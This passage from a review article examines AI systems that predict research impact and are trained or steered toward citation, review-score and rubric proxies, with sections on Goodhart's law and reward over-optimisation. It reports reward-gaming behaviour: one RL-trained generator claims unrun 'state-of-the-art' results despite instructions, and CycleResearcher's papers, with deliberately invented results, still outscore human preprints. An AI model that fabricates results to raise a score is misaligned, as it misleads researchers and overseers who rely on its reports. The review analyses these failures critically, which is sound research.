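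*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such predictions make research faster. The study used an AI research agent, a system in which a language model writes, runs and revises machine learning programs without human help. Writing a program takes little time, but running it can take hours. At each step, the agent therefore wrote 15 versions of its next program, a model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. The model could read the plans, the code and the scores of earlier programs.

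In a second design, the model could also spend five minutes on pilot experiments before choosing. It ran simplified versions of the programs, for example with less data or fewer training rounds.

Foster and colleagues gave the agent 24 hours on each of 20 tasks and repeated every task ten times. On their scale, 0 is the worst score any agent had obtained on a task and 1 is the best published result.

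| How the agent chose which program to run | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the programs | 0.711 |
| A model also ran pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| The agent ran all 15 and kept the best, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 |

Reading gave about 40% of the improvement from running everything, and pilots gave about 70%. Both designs reached the random method's final score after about 15 hours. But the gains are fairly small. On a randomly chosen task, a run guided by reading beat an unguided run about 59% of the time, and the margin of error only just excludes 50%.

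Pilots made a larger difference in a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs. After reading the programs, three leading models picked the better one between 64.7% and 67.4% of the time. Five minutes of pilot experiments raised accuracy to 78.5%, and four hours raised it to 84.0%. The labels may exaggerate this advantage. Foster and colleagues defined the better program as the one that led to the higher score after further revisions, but the earlier agents had spent more effort revising programs with good initial scores, and pilots measure something close to an initial score. The full 24-hour runs also favoured pilots, though, so a short trial probably gave the model information it couldn't get by reading.

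### Matching ideas to later papers

Besides running an idea, one can check it by seeing whether other researchers later pursue something similar. *HindSight* does this in retrospect for 200 ideas on ten AI topics, all written by the language model Llama 3.3. The model could search papers from before June 2023 for half of the ideas and received only the topic for the rest.

A program compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, using embeddings, and counted a paper as a match if the similarity was at least 0.96. Each matching paper received a score of

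h = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue,

where citations are on a scale from 0 for the least cited paper in the pool to 1 for the most cited, and venue is 1 for seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea's score is that of its best match, or 0 if it has none.

Of the ideas based on a literature search, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of those written without a search. The two groups' average scores were 0.297 and 0.119. Qwen3-32B gave the two groups almost identical overall ratings, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but rated the ideas written without a search as more novel and more likely to have an impact.

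The previous section's correlation of −0.29 between novelty ratings and the *HindSight* score comes from the ideas based on a search. For the same ideas, the score's correlation was −0.23 with the judge's impact ratings and 0.25 with its feasibility ratings. Among the other 100 ideas, the score's correlation with novelty ratings was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

*HindSight* presents the negative correlation as evidence that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. In one example that supports this reading, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI systems that was too vague to match any paper. But the correlation would also be negative if the judge rated novelty well. Most researchers work on established topics, so an unusual idea should resemble few papers, including later ones.

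The score is also a weak measure of impact. The median idea based on a search scored 0.403. A paper at a leading conference gets 0.4 for its venue alone, which leaves 0.003 for citations. A few extremely cited papers stretched the citation scale so far that the citations of an ordinarily successful paper added almost nothing. A high score mostly means that an idea resembles at least one paper from a leading conference.

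Some matches may reflect leakage. Llama 3.3's knowledge extends to December 2023, which overlaps by six months with the period that counts as later work. One of the best matches paired an idea for controlling image generation with IP-Adapter, a method with 1,397 citations that came out in August 2023, so the model may have read about it. Leakage alone wouldn't explain the difference between the two groups of ideas, because both came from the same model, but a search could have helped the model recall what it had read.

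### Agents ranking their own experiments

Later papers contain no evidence about ideas that nobody pursued, so a complete test would try every idea, including those that looked bad. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) did this with small experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once alone and once as a team of several copies. For each paper, the model or team proposed five inexpensive experiments, ranked them and estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold it had set. One model's provider refused one of the 84 requests, which left 415 experiments. Separate copies of two of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then attempted all of them, and 412 ran to completion.

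Three language models audited the finished experiments and ranked each set of five by research value. The agent's first choice matched the auditors' in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, with the agent's ranking only 3 percentage points better (uncertainty range −8 to 15). The agent largely ranked the experiments in the order it had written them, and its first choice was the first one written in 47% of cases.

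Kanke found that agents tended to write the obvious experiments first. The six models listed the follow-ups they would expect from the paper alone. Those lists included 61% of the experiments that agents wrote first, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth. The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so the 38% may partly reflect a shared preference for them among agents and auditors.

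In this study, 194 of the 415 experiments were labelled sound, valuable and new, and the agents' first choices were no more likely than random picks to be among them. All the labels came from models. Before the experiments ran, two models separately searched the literature to judge whether each one was new. The three auditors knew the results but had no human judgements to check their own against, and two of them were also among the six models under test.

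Forecasts of the results can be scored without relying on anyone's view of research value, apart from the agent's own choice of threshold. Kanke used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The agents averaged 0.192. Always forecasting the rate at which such events happened for the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the agents had some ability to predict results. But a fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five short descriptions, did about as well. The agents had also read the paper's code and searched the literature, but this extra work didn't measurably improve their forecasts.

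Whether an experiment passed its threshold didn't determine whether it was useful. In one case, four agents tested the same hypothesis, and all four results supported it. Three agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Half of the sound experiments that didn't pass still gave clear evidence about the hypothesis, mostly against it. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts or frequent passes could do well by proposing experiments with predictable results.

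### Where preference and outcome diverge

The accuracy figures from these studies need care, because guessing scores differently in each.

| Study | What the model had to pick | Source of the answer | Guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | The proposal a safety researcher preferred | Researchers' scores | 50% | 60% for the best model |
| Fan and colleagues | The proposal a particular researcher preferred | That researcher's choices | 25% | 69% |
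| Mule and colleagues | The idea with the better published result | Leaderboards | 25% | 77%, or 46–49% in other fields |
| Foster and colleagues | The program that led to a higher score | Test scores | 50% | 65–67% from reading, 79% with five-minute pilots |
| Kanke | The most valuable of five experiments | Model auditors | 20% | 38% |

None of these studies checked the same proposals against both expert preferences and later results. The best evidence on how the two relate comes from Si and colleagues' 43 projects, in which ratings before execution mostly predicted ratings afterwards only weakly. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals, and the researchers who rated them spent less time on each one than Si and colleagues' reviewers did. A model that reproduced the TASTE labels perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes those researchers made about what would work.

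Mule and colleagues' ideas share a leaderboard and Foster and colleagues' programs share a task, so outcome scores can show which is better, but not whether the task was worth doing. In 74 of TASTE's 92 pairs, the proposals address different questions, such as how to monitor AI systems and how to study deliberately misaligned ones. Even if both projects succeeded, researchers would still have to decide which result mattered more.

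Whether later researchers pursue an idea also depends partly on preference, since they choose what to work on. In Zhong and colleagues' study, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no later paper, so their ratings were broadly consistent with the later literature. The language model's novelty judgments in *HindSight* were not. This difference may come from using experts rather than a language model, or from rating proposals overall rather than for novelty, since an expert can think an idea is novel and still rate it low overall.

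The two standards also differ on experiments that are likely to fail. An expert may want an experiment because either result would settle an important question. A model trained to pick the method with the higher score would avoid that experiment if the new method was likely to score lower. Pilot experiments don't solve this, since they show only whether a method is likely to work. They also require a quick, cheap version of the experiment. Foster and colleagues could test a program in five minutes, but a drug trial that needs five years to show an effect can't be shortened that way.

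## What happens when models are trained or steered towards high predicted impact?

Researchers can use a predictor of impact to change what another model writes, as well as to rank existing proposals. They can train the other model to write ideas with high predicted impact, or have it write many drafts and keep the one the predictor scores highest. Studies of both approaches report large gains, but language models did most of the judging, and none of the studies tested whether the ideas led to better or more cited research.

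### How Scientific Thinker learns from comparisons

Tong and colleagues trained a model called Scientific Thinker to propose follow-up research. Given the title and abstract of a published paper (the seed paper), it writes a title and abstract for a new project. One seed paper examined whether RL on checkable answers can teach language models to do things they couldn't already do. Scientific Thinker proposed a bonus for lines of reasoning that are unlikely but have high potential. Its reasoning before the answer mentioned "maybe a confidence threshold" as a way to measure potential.

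An open-ended task like this has no correct answer to reward, and Tong and colleagues consider it more reliable to compare two ideas than to score one. They therefore hold a tournament. For each seed paper, the model writes eight ideas, and Scientific Judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. An idea's reward is its win rate,

r = comparisons won / (G − 1),

where *G* is the number of ideas in the group.

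Suppose a group has only four ideas. A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373. As in the judge's training, each idea's advantage is its win rate minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This gives A about 1.34, B 0.45, C −0.45 and D −1.34, so the model learns to write more like A and B.

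These advantages depend only on the order within the group. Four poor ideas get the same advantages as four excellent ones, so the best of the poor ones still gets 1.34. The judge also has to pick a winner when two ideas are equally good, and the model then learns from an arbitrary choice. Training can still improve the ideas, since each update favours those the judge ranked highest. But the average reward can't be used to track improvement, because every comparison has exactly one winner and the average is therefore always 0.5.

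The judge's task here also differs from the one it learned. It was trained on finished papers, but now it compares abstracts of research that nobody has done. It is instructed to pick the one with more citations, assuming that both appeared at the same time. Scientific Thinker is instructed to write an abstract like that of a typical academic paper. Typical abstracts report results, and the judge has no information about whether anyone obtained them.

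Tong and colleagues used the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the judge as the reward model. They set the penalty for moving away from the starting model at a thirtieth of the value they had used to train the judge. This weaker penalty allowed Scientific Thinker's writing to change more in whatever direction the judge rewarded.

### Did Scientific Thinker's ideas improve?

Tong and colleagues trained two sizes of Scientific Thinker on 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025. They tested each on 200 other papers from those months and 200 from August to December. For every test paper, the trained model and its starting version each generated an idea. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which idea was better. If training had changed nothing, the trained model would have won about 50% of the time.

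| Trained model | Reward model | Wins, January–July papers | Wins, August–December papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 30 billion parameters | The same judge before citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | Scientific Judge | 76.5% | 76.0% |

The second row shows that most of the gain came from writing what a language model without citation training would pick. On the January–July papers, training with an ordinary language model as the judge gave 23 of the 31.5 percentage points by which the larger model exceeded 50%. Citation training seems to have added something, because the gaps of 8.5 and 12.5 points are together too large to be explained by chance.

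Training also raised the larger model's average win rate against the three evaluators' own ideas from 30.3% to 54.2%, including 61.0% against GPT-5.2 and 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. In each of these comparisons, one of the three voters had written the competing idea. If language models favour their own writing, this would have lowered Scientific Thinker's win rate, so it is no reason to doubt the gain.

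A better reason for doubt is that Tong and colleagues gave the evaluators and the reward model the same prompt, which was to pick the paper with the higher citation count. They defend the evaluators by noting that their majority vote was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers from the main citation test. This shows that the evaluators can recognise well-cited papers by human authors, but not that they can judge ideas from a model trained to score well with a similar judge. For example, abstracts that describe very large experiments may collect more citations because the experiments produced useful data. A model can learn to describe such an experiment without anyone running it, and the reward model and the evaluators could then both make the mistake of favouring its abstract.

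Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on language models and that nobody tested the ideas. The closest human evidence comes from Gu and Krenn's study of Max Planck group leaders, who found ideas built on concepts with high predicted citations no more interesting than ideas built on random concepts. Gu and Krenn chose the concepts in advance and did no training, so their finding doesn't refute the result for Scientific Thinker, but it is a reason to want human ratings before accepting that result.

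### Rewarding ideas for a fixed goal

In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object that Scientific Judge learned from pairs of papers with different aims. Such a judge may respond to how popular a topic is or how an abstract words its results, rather than how well the idea serves its purpose. They therefore trained a model that receives a research goal and proposes a way to achieve it.

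Kale and colleagues sampled about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024. They had a language model split each paper into a goal and an idea, and told it to leave out the results. They then divided each paper's citations by its age in years and used the result to sort the papers into five bins, numbered 0 to 4. The reward for each bin is 1.25 times its number.

| Citations per year | Label | Reward |
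|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.32 | Zero or very low | 0 |
| Above 0.32 and below 5 | Low | 1.25 |
| 5 to below 15 | Medium | 2.5 |
| 15 to below 40 | High | 3.75 |
| 40 or more | Very high | 5 |

A paper with 90 citations after three years averages 30 a year, so its label is High and its reward is 3.75. A new idea has no citations, so a reward model based on Qwen3-8B predicts the label from the goal and the idea, and the idea gets the reward for the predicted label. Dividing citations by age doesn't correct for differences between topics, so popular topics keep their advantage.

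The reward model predicted the exact bin for 48.0% of test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. It was within one bin 90.6% of the time. GPT-5 was not trained on these labels, so it may have done worse partly because it lacked information about the bin boundaries, as with the journal tiers. But its rank correlation with the labels, which depends less on the boundaries, was also lower, at 0.402 compared with 0.756. The test papers came from the same years as the training papers, which makes the task easier than forecasting.

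Much of this accuracy may come from the goals. Kale and colleagues also tried simple statistical models that use only the words in a text. One of these predicted the correct bin for 34.5% of papers from the goal alone, 35.6% from the idea alone and 36.2% from both, so adding the idea to the goal raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

This matters because the ideas that compete during RL all have the same goal, so the reward model has to distinguish better from worse approaches to the same problem. It was neither trained nor tested on that comparison, because each goal in the data comes from one paper and has only one idea. A language model probably captures more about an idea than a word count does, but the 48.0% doesn't measure how well it can rank rival ideas. The objection to Scientific Judge therefore applies here too, in a weaker form.

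Kale and colleagues first fine-tuned a second copy of Qwen3-8B to reproduce the published ideas from their goals. During RL, this model then wrote four ideas for each goal. If the predicted labels are Medium, High, High and Very high, the rewards are 2.5, 3.75, 3.75 and 5, and the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A group with labels of Very low, Low, Low and Medium gets exactly the same advantages, because the adjustment within each group removes any difference between a good group and a bad one. If all four ideas fall in the same bin, the model learns nothing from them. Unlike a win rate, the average reward can still rise during training, so it can be used to track progress on the proxy.

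### How independent is the held-out evaluation?

Kale and colleagues trained the reward model and the generator on different papers, and used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as evaluators so that the reward model wouldn't grade the generator it had helped train. For each of 7,472 test goals, an evaluator received the published idea, its impact label and the generated idea. The evaluator then judged whether the generated idea would make a scientific contribution comparable to or greater than the published one, with instructions to answer no if unsure. The table gives the share of generated ideas that passed, which Kale and colleagues call the impact rate.

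| Evaluator | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 27.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 59.5% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| Majority vote | 30.7% | 26.6% | 51.7% |

All three evaluators preferred the RL model, so its lead doesn't depend on a single evaluator. The pass rates themselves mean little, since the same ideas passed 82% of the time with GPT-4.1 as the evaluator and 20% with GPT-5.1. They also don't show that half of the ideas would have high impact, because an idea can pass by being comparable to a published idea from a paper that nobody cited.

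This design avoids the most direct form of circularity, because the evaluators were not trained on citations and played no part in the reward. The published ideas also give them a concrete standard. But the citation counts for those ideas don't show how the generated ones would fare. They only help set how demanding the evaluator is, and a language model still judges each generated idea from its text.

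That opinion may depend heavily on how detailed the ideas are. Kale and colleagues report that the RL model's ideas name more components and describe more clearly how they interact. Specificity was one of the evaluators' criteria, so, as with the expert votes in *Ideation Arena*, the added detail may have raised the scores even if the methods were no better.

A model might also score well by inventing results, as one published example suggests. The RL model had to propose a way to tell real faces from fake ones using colour, infrared and depth images. Its instructions banned any discussion of expected results, and specifically the term "state-of-the-art". It nevertheless wrote that its design achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", though nobody had built it. The paper presents this idea as one that passed, and attributes the success to the idea's concrete architecture.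 A single example can't show how often the RL model invents results, or whether the claim affected the verdict, but a fair test would remove such claims before evaluation.

Kale and colleagues also gave more credit for matching influential papers. They weighted each success by the published paper's bin number plus one, so matching a Very high paper counts five times as much as matching one in the lowest bin. These weighted scores appear to contain an error. The RL model's 3,860 successes by majority vote would average at least 0.93 per test goal even if as many as possible came from the lowest bins, but the paper reports 0.763. The scores therefore can't show whether the model can match highly cited work.

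People took part only at the start, when they helped choose the prompt for extracting goals and ideas from papers. No experts in the topics compared the generated ideas with the published ones.

### Choosing the best of 32 drafts

A language model can be steered towards predicted impact without being trained. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) generate 32 proposals with a language model and keep the one that their predictor scores highest. The predictor is a small neural network that takes the date and an embedding of the title and abstract. They trained it on arXiv papers to predict citations and PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from well-cited papers. For papers from early 2021, its five-year forecasts had a rank correlation with the actual values of 0.62 for citations and 0.47 for PageRank. Li and Jacobson choose proposals by predicted PageRank, despite the lower accuracy,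 because earlier research found that PageRank identifies milestone papers better than citation counts do.

Each proposal is a title and abstract in which Claude Haiku 4.5 combines an old paper with a new one from the same field. The old paper comes from the top 1% by PageRank and the new one from the top 5% by predicted PageRank. Li and Jacobson compared this system with two alternatives. In the first, Haiku itself chose the new papers and the best of the 32 proposals. In the second, the new paper was a random one from the field, and Haiku wrote a single proposal.

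GPT-5.4 compared the results in 300 trials, seeing each pair in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the trial counted as a tie. Li and Jacobson also compared the same pairs using the predictor's own scores.

| Comparison | GPT-5.4's choice | The predictor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's selection against no selection | 48.3% to 36.0% | 100% to 0% |
| Haiku's selection against no selection | 69.7% to 16.0% | 79.0% to 21.0% |
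| Predictor's selection against Haiku's selection | 22.0% to 62.0% | 96.3% to 3.7% |

The bottom row is an unusually clear example of circular evaluation. The predictor's selections beat Haiku's almost every time on the predictor's own scores, but GPT-5.4 chose Haiku's by nearly three to one. Li and Jacobson call the predictor's result largely tautological. Even if the predictor's scores were random, the highest of 32 would beat a separate random score 97% of the time (32 out of 33). A near-perfect win rate on the measure used for selection is therefore no evidence that the ideas are better.

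GPT-5.4 isn't a neutral judge either. It comes from a different company than Haiku, but Li and Jacobson point out that language models share preferences because they are trained on similar data in similar ways. Haiku may have chosen proposals that language models tend to favor, and GPT-5.4 may then have favored them for the same reasons. Without human ratings or later citations, we can't tell from this experiment which selector was better.

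In GPT-5.4's separate ratings, citation-based selection raised significance by 0.82 points out of 10 and clarity by 0.24 compared with no selection, with no measurable effect on novelty or technical soundness. This is what one might hope for from a predictor of impact, but the predictor also chose the new papers, so the comparison changes two things at once. A proposal that builds on a paper with high predicted impact may seem more significant simply because its topic is popular.

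This result seems to conflict with the one for Scientific Thinker, where using a citation-trained judge led to higher win rates than using an ordinary language model. The evaluators' instructions may explain the conflict. Tong and colleagues asked which paper would have more citations, while Li and Jacobson asked about novelty, soundness, significance and clarity. The experiments also differ in their predictors and in whether they trained the writer. But if the instructions are the reason, citation-based steering makes proposals look more citable to language models without making them look better on other criteria.

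Li and Jacobson suggest combining the two selectors. They also suggest tracking how many citations the generated abstracts receive, although someone would first have to do the research and publish it.

### Training on simulated peer reviews

Researchers have tried to optimise simulated review scores as well as citations. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early example, trained a model to write whole machine learning papers that score well with a simulated review panel. The panel, CycleReviewer, is a language model fine-tuned on reviews of 4,189 submissions to ICLR 2024. It writes several reviews of each paper, from the harshest to the most generous, and averages their scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

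CycleReviewer predicted papers' scores with 26.9% less error than individual human reviewers. Individual reviewers disagree so much that a model can have a lower error than one of them without understanding a paper better (see the earlier calculation of the ceiling on prediction).

The writing model, CycleResearcher, starts from a list of references with their abstracts and writes three papers. CycleReviewer scores all three, and the best and worst form a training pair. Training then raises the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the better paper relative to the worse one. Averaging per token prevents length alone from favoring either paper. If the scores were 4.8, 5.1 and 5.5, the model would learn to write more like the third paper and less like the first, and the second would not be used. As in Scientific Thinker's tournament, the best paper serves as the good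 example even if all of them are bad. Weng and colleagues repeat the process with new papers from the updated model.

The CycleResearcher team had the model invent its experimental results to save time. Its papers averaged 5.36 in simulated review, compared with 5.24 for preprints by human researchers and 5.69 for accepted papers. These scores suggest that the model learned to write papers in the expected form. They also expose a weakness of the reward, since papers about experiments that nobody ran outscored the average human preprint. Reviewers who read only the text often can't detect invented data, and neither can a model trained on their reviews.

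Weng and colleagues say the results in the generated papers are fabricated, and warn at the top of their own paper that they aren't advocating the use of language models to write papers. In a working system, other models would write the code and run the experiments. Weng and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, but their comparison with preprints and accepted papers relies on simulated scores. The generated papers' findings weren't real, so even an expert's favourable opinion could only apply to the question, the plan and the writing.

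### Revising papers to raise their predicted citations

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest human evidence, though for the less ambitious task of rewriting existing papers. The system first searches for a rubric, a list of scoring criteria, that predicts citations. One language model proposes criteria, and a second scores papers on each. A statistical model then uses these scores to predict a paper's citation count twelve months after it comes out. The system keeps the most accurate rubric so far, changes it and tries again, for up to 200 rounds. The data are 26,707 papers from recent ICLR and NeurIPS conferences.

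The best rubric's predictions were off by 1.92 citations on average, compared with about 2.65 for embeddings of the papers and about 5 for human review scores. It is hard to tell how good 1.92 is. The papers in the data averaged only 2.07 citations, because Zhao and colleagues counted only those that Semantic Scholar classes as influential. Predicting zero for every paper would therefore give an average error of 2.07. But they also report an error of 5.3 for always predicting the average, which is impossible if the test papers also averaged 2.07. The test papers may have had more citations than the rest, in which case the rubric did better than the comparison with zero suggests.

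In the second stage, a language model edits a paper to raise its average score on the rubric. It replaces passages of text but is told not to change the results, and the program blocks edits to tables. After each revision, the system scores the paper again and continues from the best version, for up to 120 rounds. With OpenAI's o3 model, scores rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers, 2.98 for clearly rejected ones and 1.67 for clearly accepted ones. When the editor was told only to raise the paper's potential impact, without the rubric, scores rose by between 1.02 and 1.24 points. The larger gains with the rubric are unsurprising, since Zhao and colleagues used the same rubric to measure both.

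The experiments in a paper are the same before and after revision, so its significance should be too. Any rise in predicted impact comes from the presentation. The prediction could still be correct, because researchers may well cite a paper more if it is easier to understand. But someone who used the rubric to choose between two projects could end up choosing the better-written one.

To check the revisions, Zhao and colleagues showed 364 pairs of original and revised papers to people who had a PhD in a relevant field or were working towards one. Three people judged each pair without knowing which version was the revision, and each chose the version they thought was higher quality. The majority preferred the revised version for 287 papers, or 79%. All three preferred it for 174 papers, and none did for 12. The revised versions got about 74% of the individual votes.

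This is solid evidence that readers think the system improves papers. The citation rubric's contribution is less clear, because readers compared the revised paper only with the original, and an ordinary request to make the text clearer might have worked as well. Testing this would require readers to compare the revision with one that the same language model made without the rubric. The readers also judged overall quality, not how much the research mattered or whether they would cite it, and the study didn't track later citations.

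The edits may also introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues admit they can't guarantee that the scientific content was unchanged. A reader comparing two versions might prefer the clearer one without noticing that it describes the method incorrectly. Researchers would be more likely to notice such errors in their own papers, and the system is meant for them to use before submission.

### What an independent check would require

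The most direct way to test a trained idea generator would be to repeat Si and colleagues' second study, with some researchers carrying out ideas from the trained model and others carrying out ideas from its starting version. The study wouldn't have to be large if the reported gains are real. If researchers carried out 20 pairs of ideas, and Scientific Thinker's idea had an 81.5% chance of turning out better in each pair, the study would have about an 85% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would require 40 projects, slightly fewer than the 43 in Si and colleagues' study, and about 4,100 hours of work at the same average of 103 hours per project.

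The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because even human experts' preference for the language model's ideas disappeared once people had carried them out. If the trained model's idea was better only 60% of the time, researchers would need about 200 pairs for a similar chance of detecting the advantage. Blind ratings by experts would take far less time, perhaps half an hour per idea. They would show whether experts, and not only language models, prefer the trained model's ideas, but they couldn't show which ideas would work.

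| System | Signal | Optimiser | Evaluator | Independent human or outcome check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Thinker (Tong and colleagues) | Citations, predicted by Scientific Judge | RL on win rates within a group | Three language models, asked which idea would have more citations | None |
| Generator for fixed goals (Kale and colleagues) | Citations per year, predicted in five bins | Fine-tuning on published ideas, then RL | Three language models, given a published idea and its label | None |
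| MIRAI (Li and Jacobson) | Predicted PageRank | Choice of the best of 32 proposals | GPT-5.4, and the predictor itself | None |
| CycleResearcher (Weng and colleagues) | Simulated review scores | Training on the best and worst of three papers | Simulated reviewers | A human evaluation, of papers with invented results |
| APRES (Zhao and colleagues) | A rubric that predicts citations | Repeated revision of the text | The same rubric | Blind readers preferred 79% of the revised papers; no check of later citations |

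## How do learned measures of significance fail when they are optimised?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. The law implies that a model that predicts citations may rank existing papers well, because nobody wrote them to score highly on it, but rank ideas poorly when another model wrote them to get a high score.

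### Four mechanisms

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The simplest is selection on noise. Every prediction contains some error, so the highest-scoring idea out of many is likely to be one that the predictor overrated. A funder that picks the proposal with the most predicted citations should therefore expect it to receive fewer than predicted, even if the predictor is right on average.

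A proxy can also fail outside the range of the data it was learned from. Among published papers, those that test a method on ten datasets may well be better than those that use two. A model that has learned this might score a proposal with 200 datasets higher still, although testing on the extra ones would use up the budget without helping to answer any question. Scientific Judge was outside its range from the start of Scientific Thinker's training, because none of the research it compared had been done yet.

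Another mistake is to act on a correlate as if it were a cause. Suppose papers that come with software get more citations mainly because researchers release software when their method works. Software is then a good sign of a working method, but adding a promise of software to a weak proposal won't make its method work.

People can game a measure deliberately, for instance by agreeing to cite one another's papers. A language model can learn to game one without planning to, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raised the score, and inventing a result may raise it.

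More data can reduce noise and widen the range of examples, but it doesn't turn a correlate into a cause, and it may not help when people adapt to the measure.

### Choosing the best of many ideas

To calculate the loss from selection on noise, suppose that the proxy and significance are both normally distributed, and express each in standard deviations from its average. An idea's expected significance is then its proxy score multiplied by the correlation between the two. The highest proxy score among 100 independent ideas is about 2.5 on average. The idea with that score has an expected significance of about 1.25 if the correlation is 0.5, and about 0.75 if it is 0.3. Selecting on significance directly would give about 2.5.

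Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same rule in another form. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent normal error, the part of a winner's lead that is real is

variance of the true value / (variance of the true value + variance of the error).

If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with true significance, its error has three times the variance of the true value, so on average only a quarter of the winning idea's lead comes from significance. If that idea scores 5 points above the mean, about 1.25 of those points come from significance and 3.75 from error.

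A correlation of 0.3 between a citation predictor's scores and significance may be realistic. Citations correlated with REF grades at about 0.1 to 0.5, depending on the field, and Li and Jacobson's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with actual citations. If citations correlate with significance at 0.5, and a predictor correlates with citations at 0.6 but has no other information about significance, then the predictor correlates with significance at 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3.

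Noise of this kind reduces the benefit of selection but never makes it harmful, whereas rare, very large errors can make it harmful. The last column of the table describes a predictor that scores 99% of ideas perfectly and overrates the other 1% by huge, random amounts, so the top-scoring idea is always the one with the largest error.

| Ideas to choose from | Significance of the winner, correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.3 | Perfect except for rare, huge errors |
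|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 1.39 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

With 100 ideas, there is a 63% chance that at least one is hugely overrated. An overrated idea is then ranked first, although its expected significance is only average. With 1,000 ideas this is almost certain, so choosing the top-ranked idea is almost no better than choosing at random. Yet this predictor would be right on 99% of random pairs. High pairwise accuracy therefore doesn't show that a predictor can safely choose the best of many ideas.

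An error distribution is heavy-tailed if very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring items. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that depend on the goal. The studies in the previous section didn't measure how the judges' errors on generated ideas are distributed, so it is unclear which column of the table is closest to reality.

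Heavy-tailed errors also weaken a common safeguard in RL, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a model can keep almost all of its original behaviour and still get a very high average reward by occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. A reward with an upper limit prevents this. Scientific Thinker's win rate can't exceed 1, and the reward that Kale and colleagues used can't exceed 5. But a limit doesn't correct errors in the ranking, so an overrated idea that wins all seven of its comparisons gets the same reward as one that deserved to win them.

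### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far one can optimise a reward model before the results get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy reward models on this model's choices between pairs of answers. They used each proxy either to pick the best of *n* answers or to train a language model with reinforcement learning. As optimisation continued, the proxy's scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell.

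The curves depend on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For the best of *n* answers it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 when *n* is 100. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score is

d(α − βd) for the best of *n*, and

d(α − β log d) for RL.

α describes how quickly the score improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from selection peaks at 1.0 when *d* is 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 gives a gain of only 0.66. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute β mostly to answers outside the proxy's training range, because normally distributed noise alone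 would never make the gold score fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the score also rises and then falls in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The RL formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in *d*, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall pattern.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

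√min(log M, K),

where *M* is the number of comparisons that the proxy learned from and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation risks doing harm. The logarithm means that data helps very slowly. To double the gain by adding data alone, a developer would have to go from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

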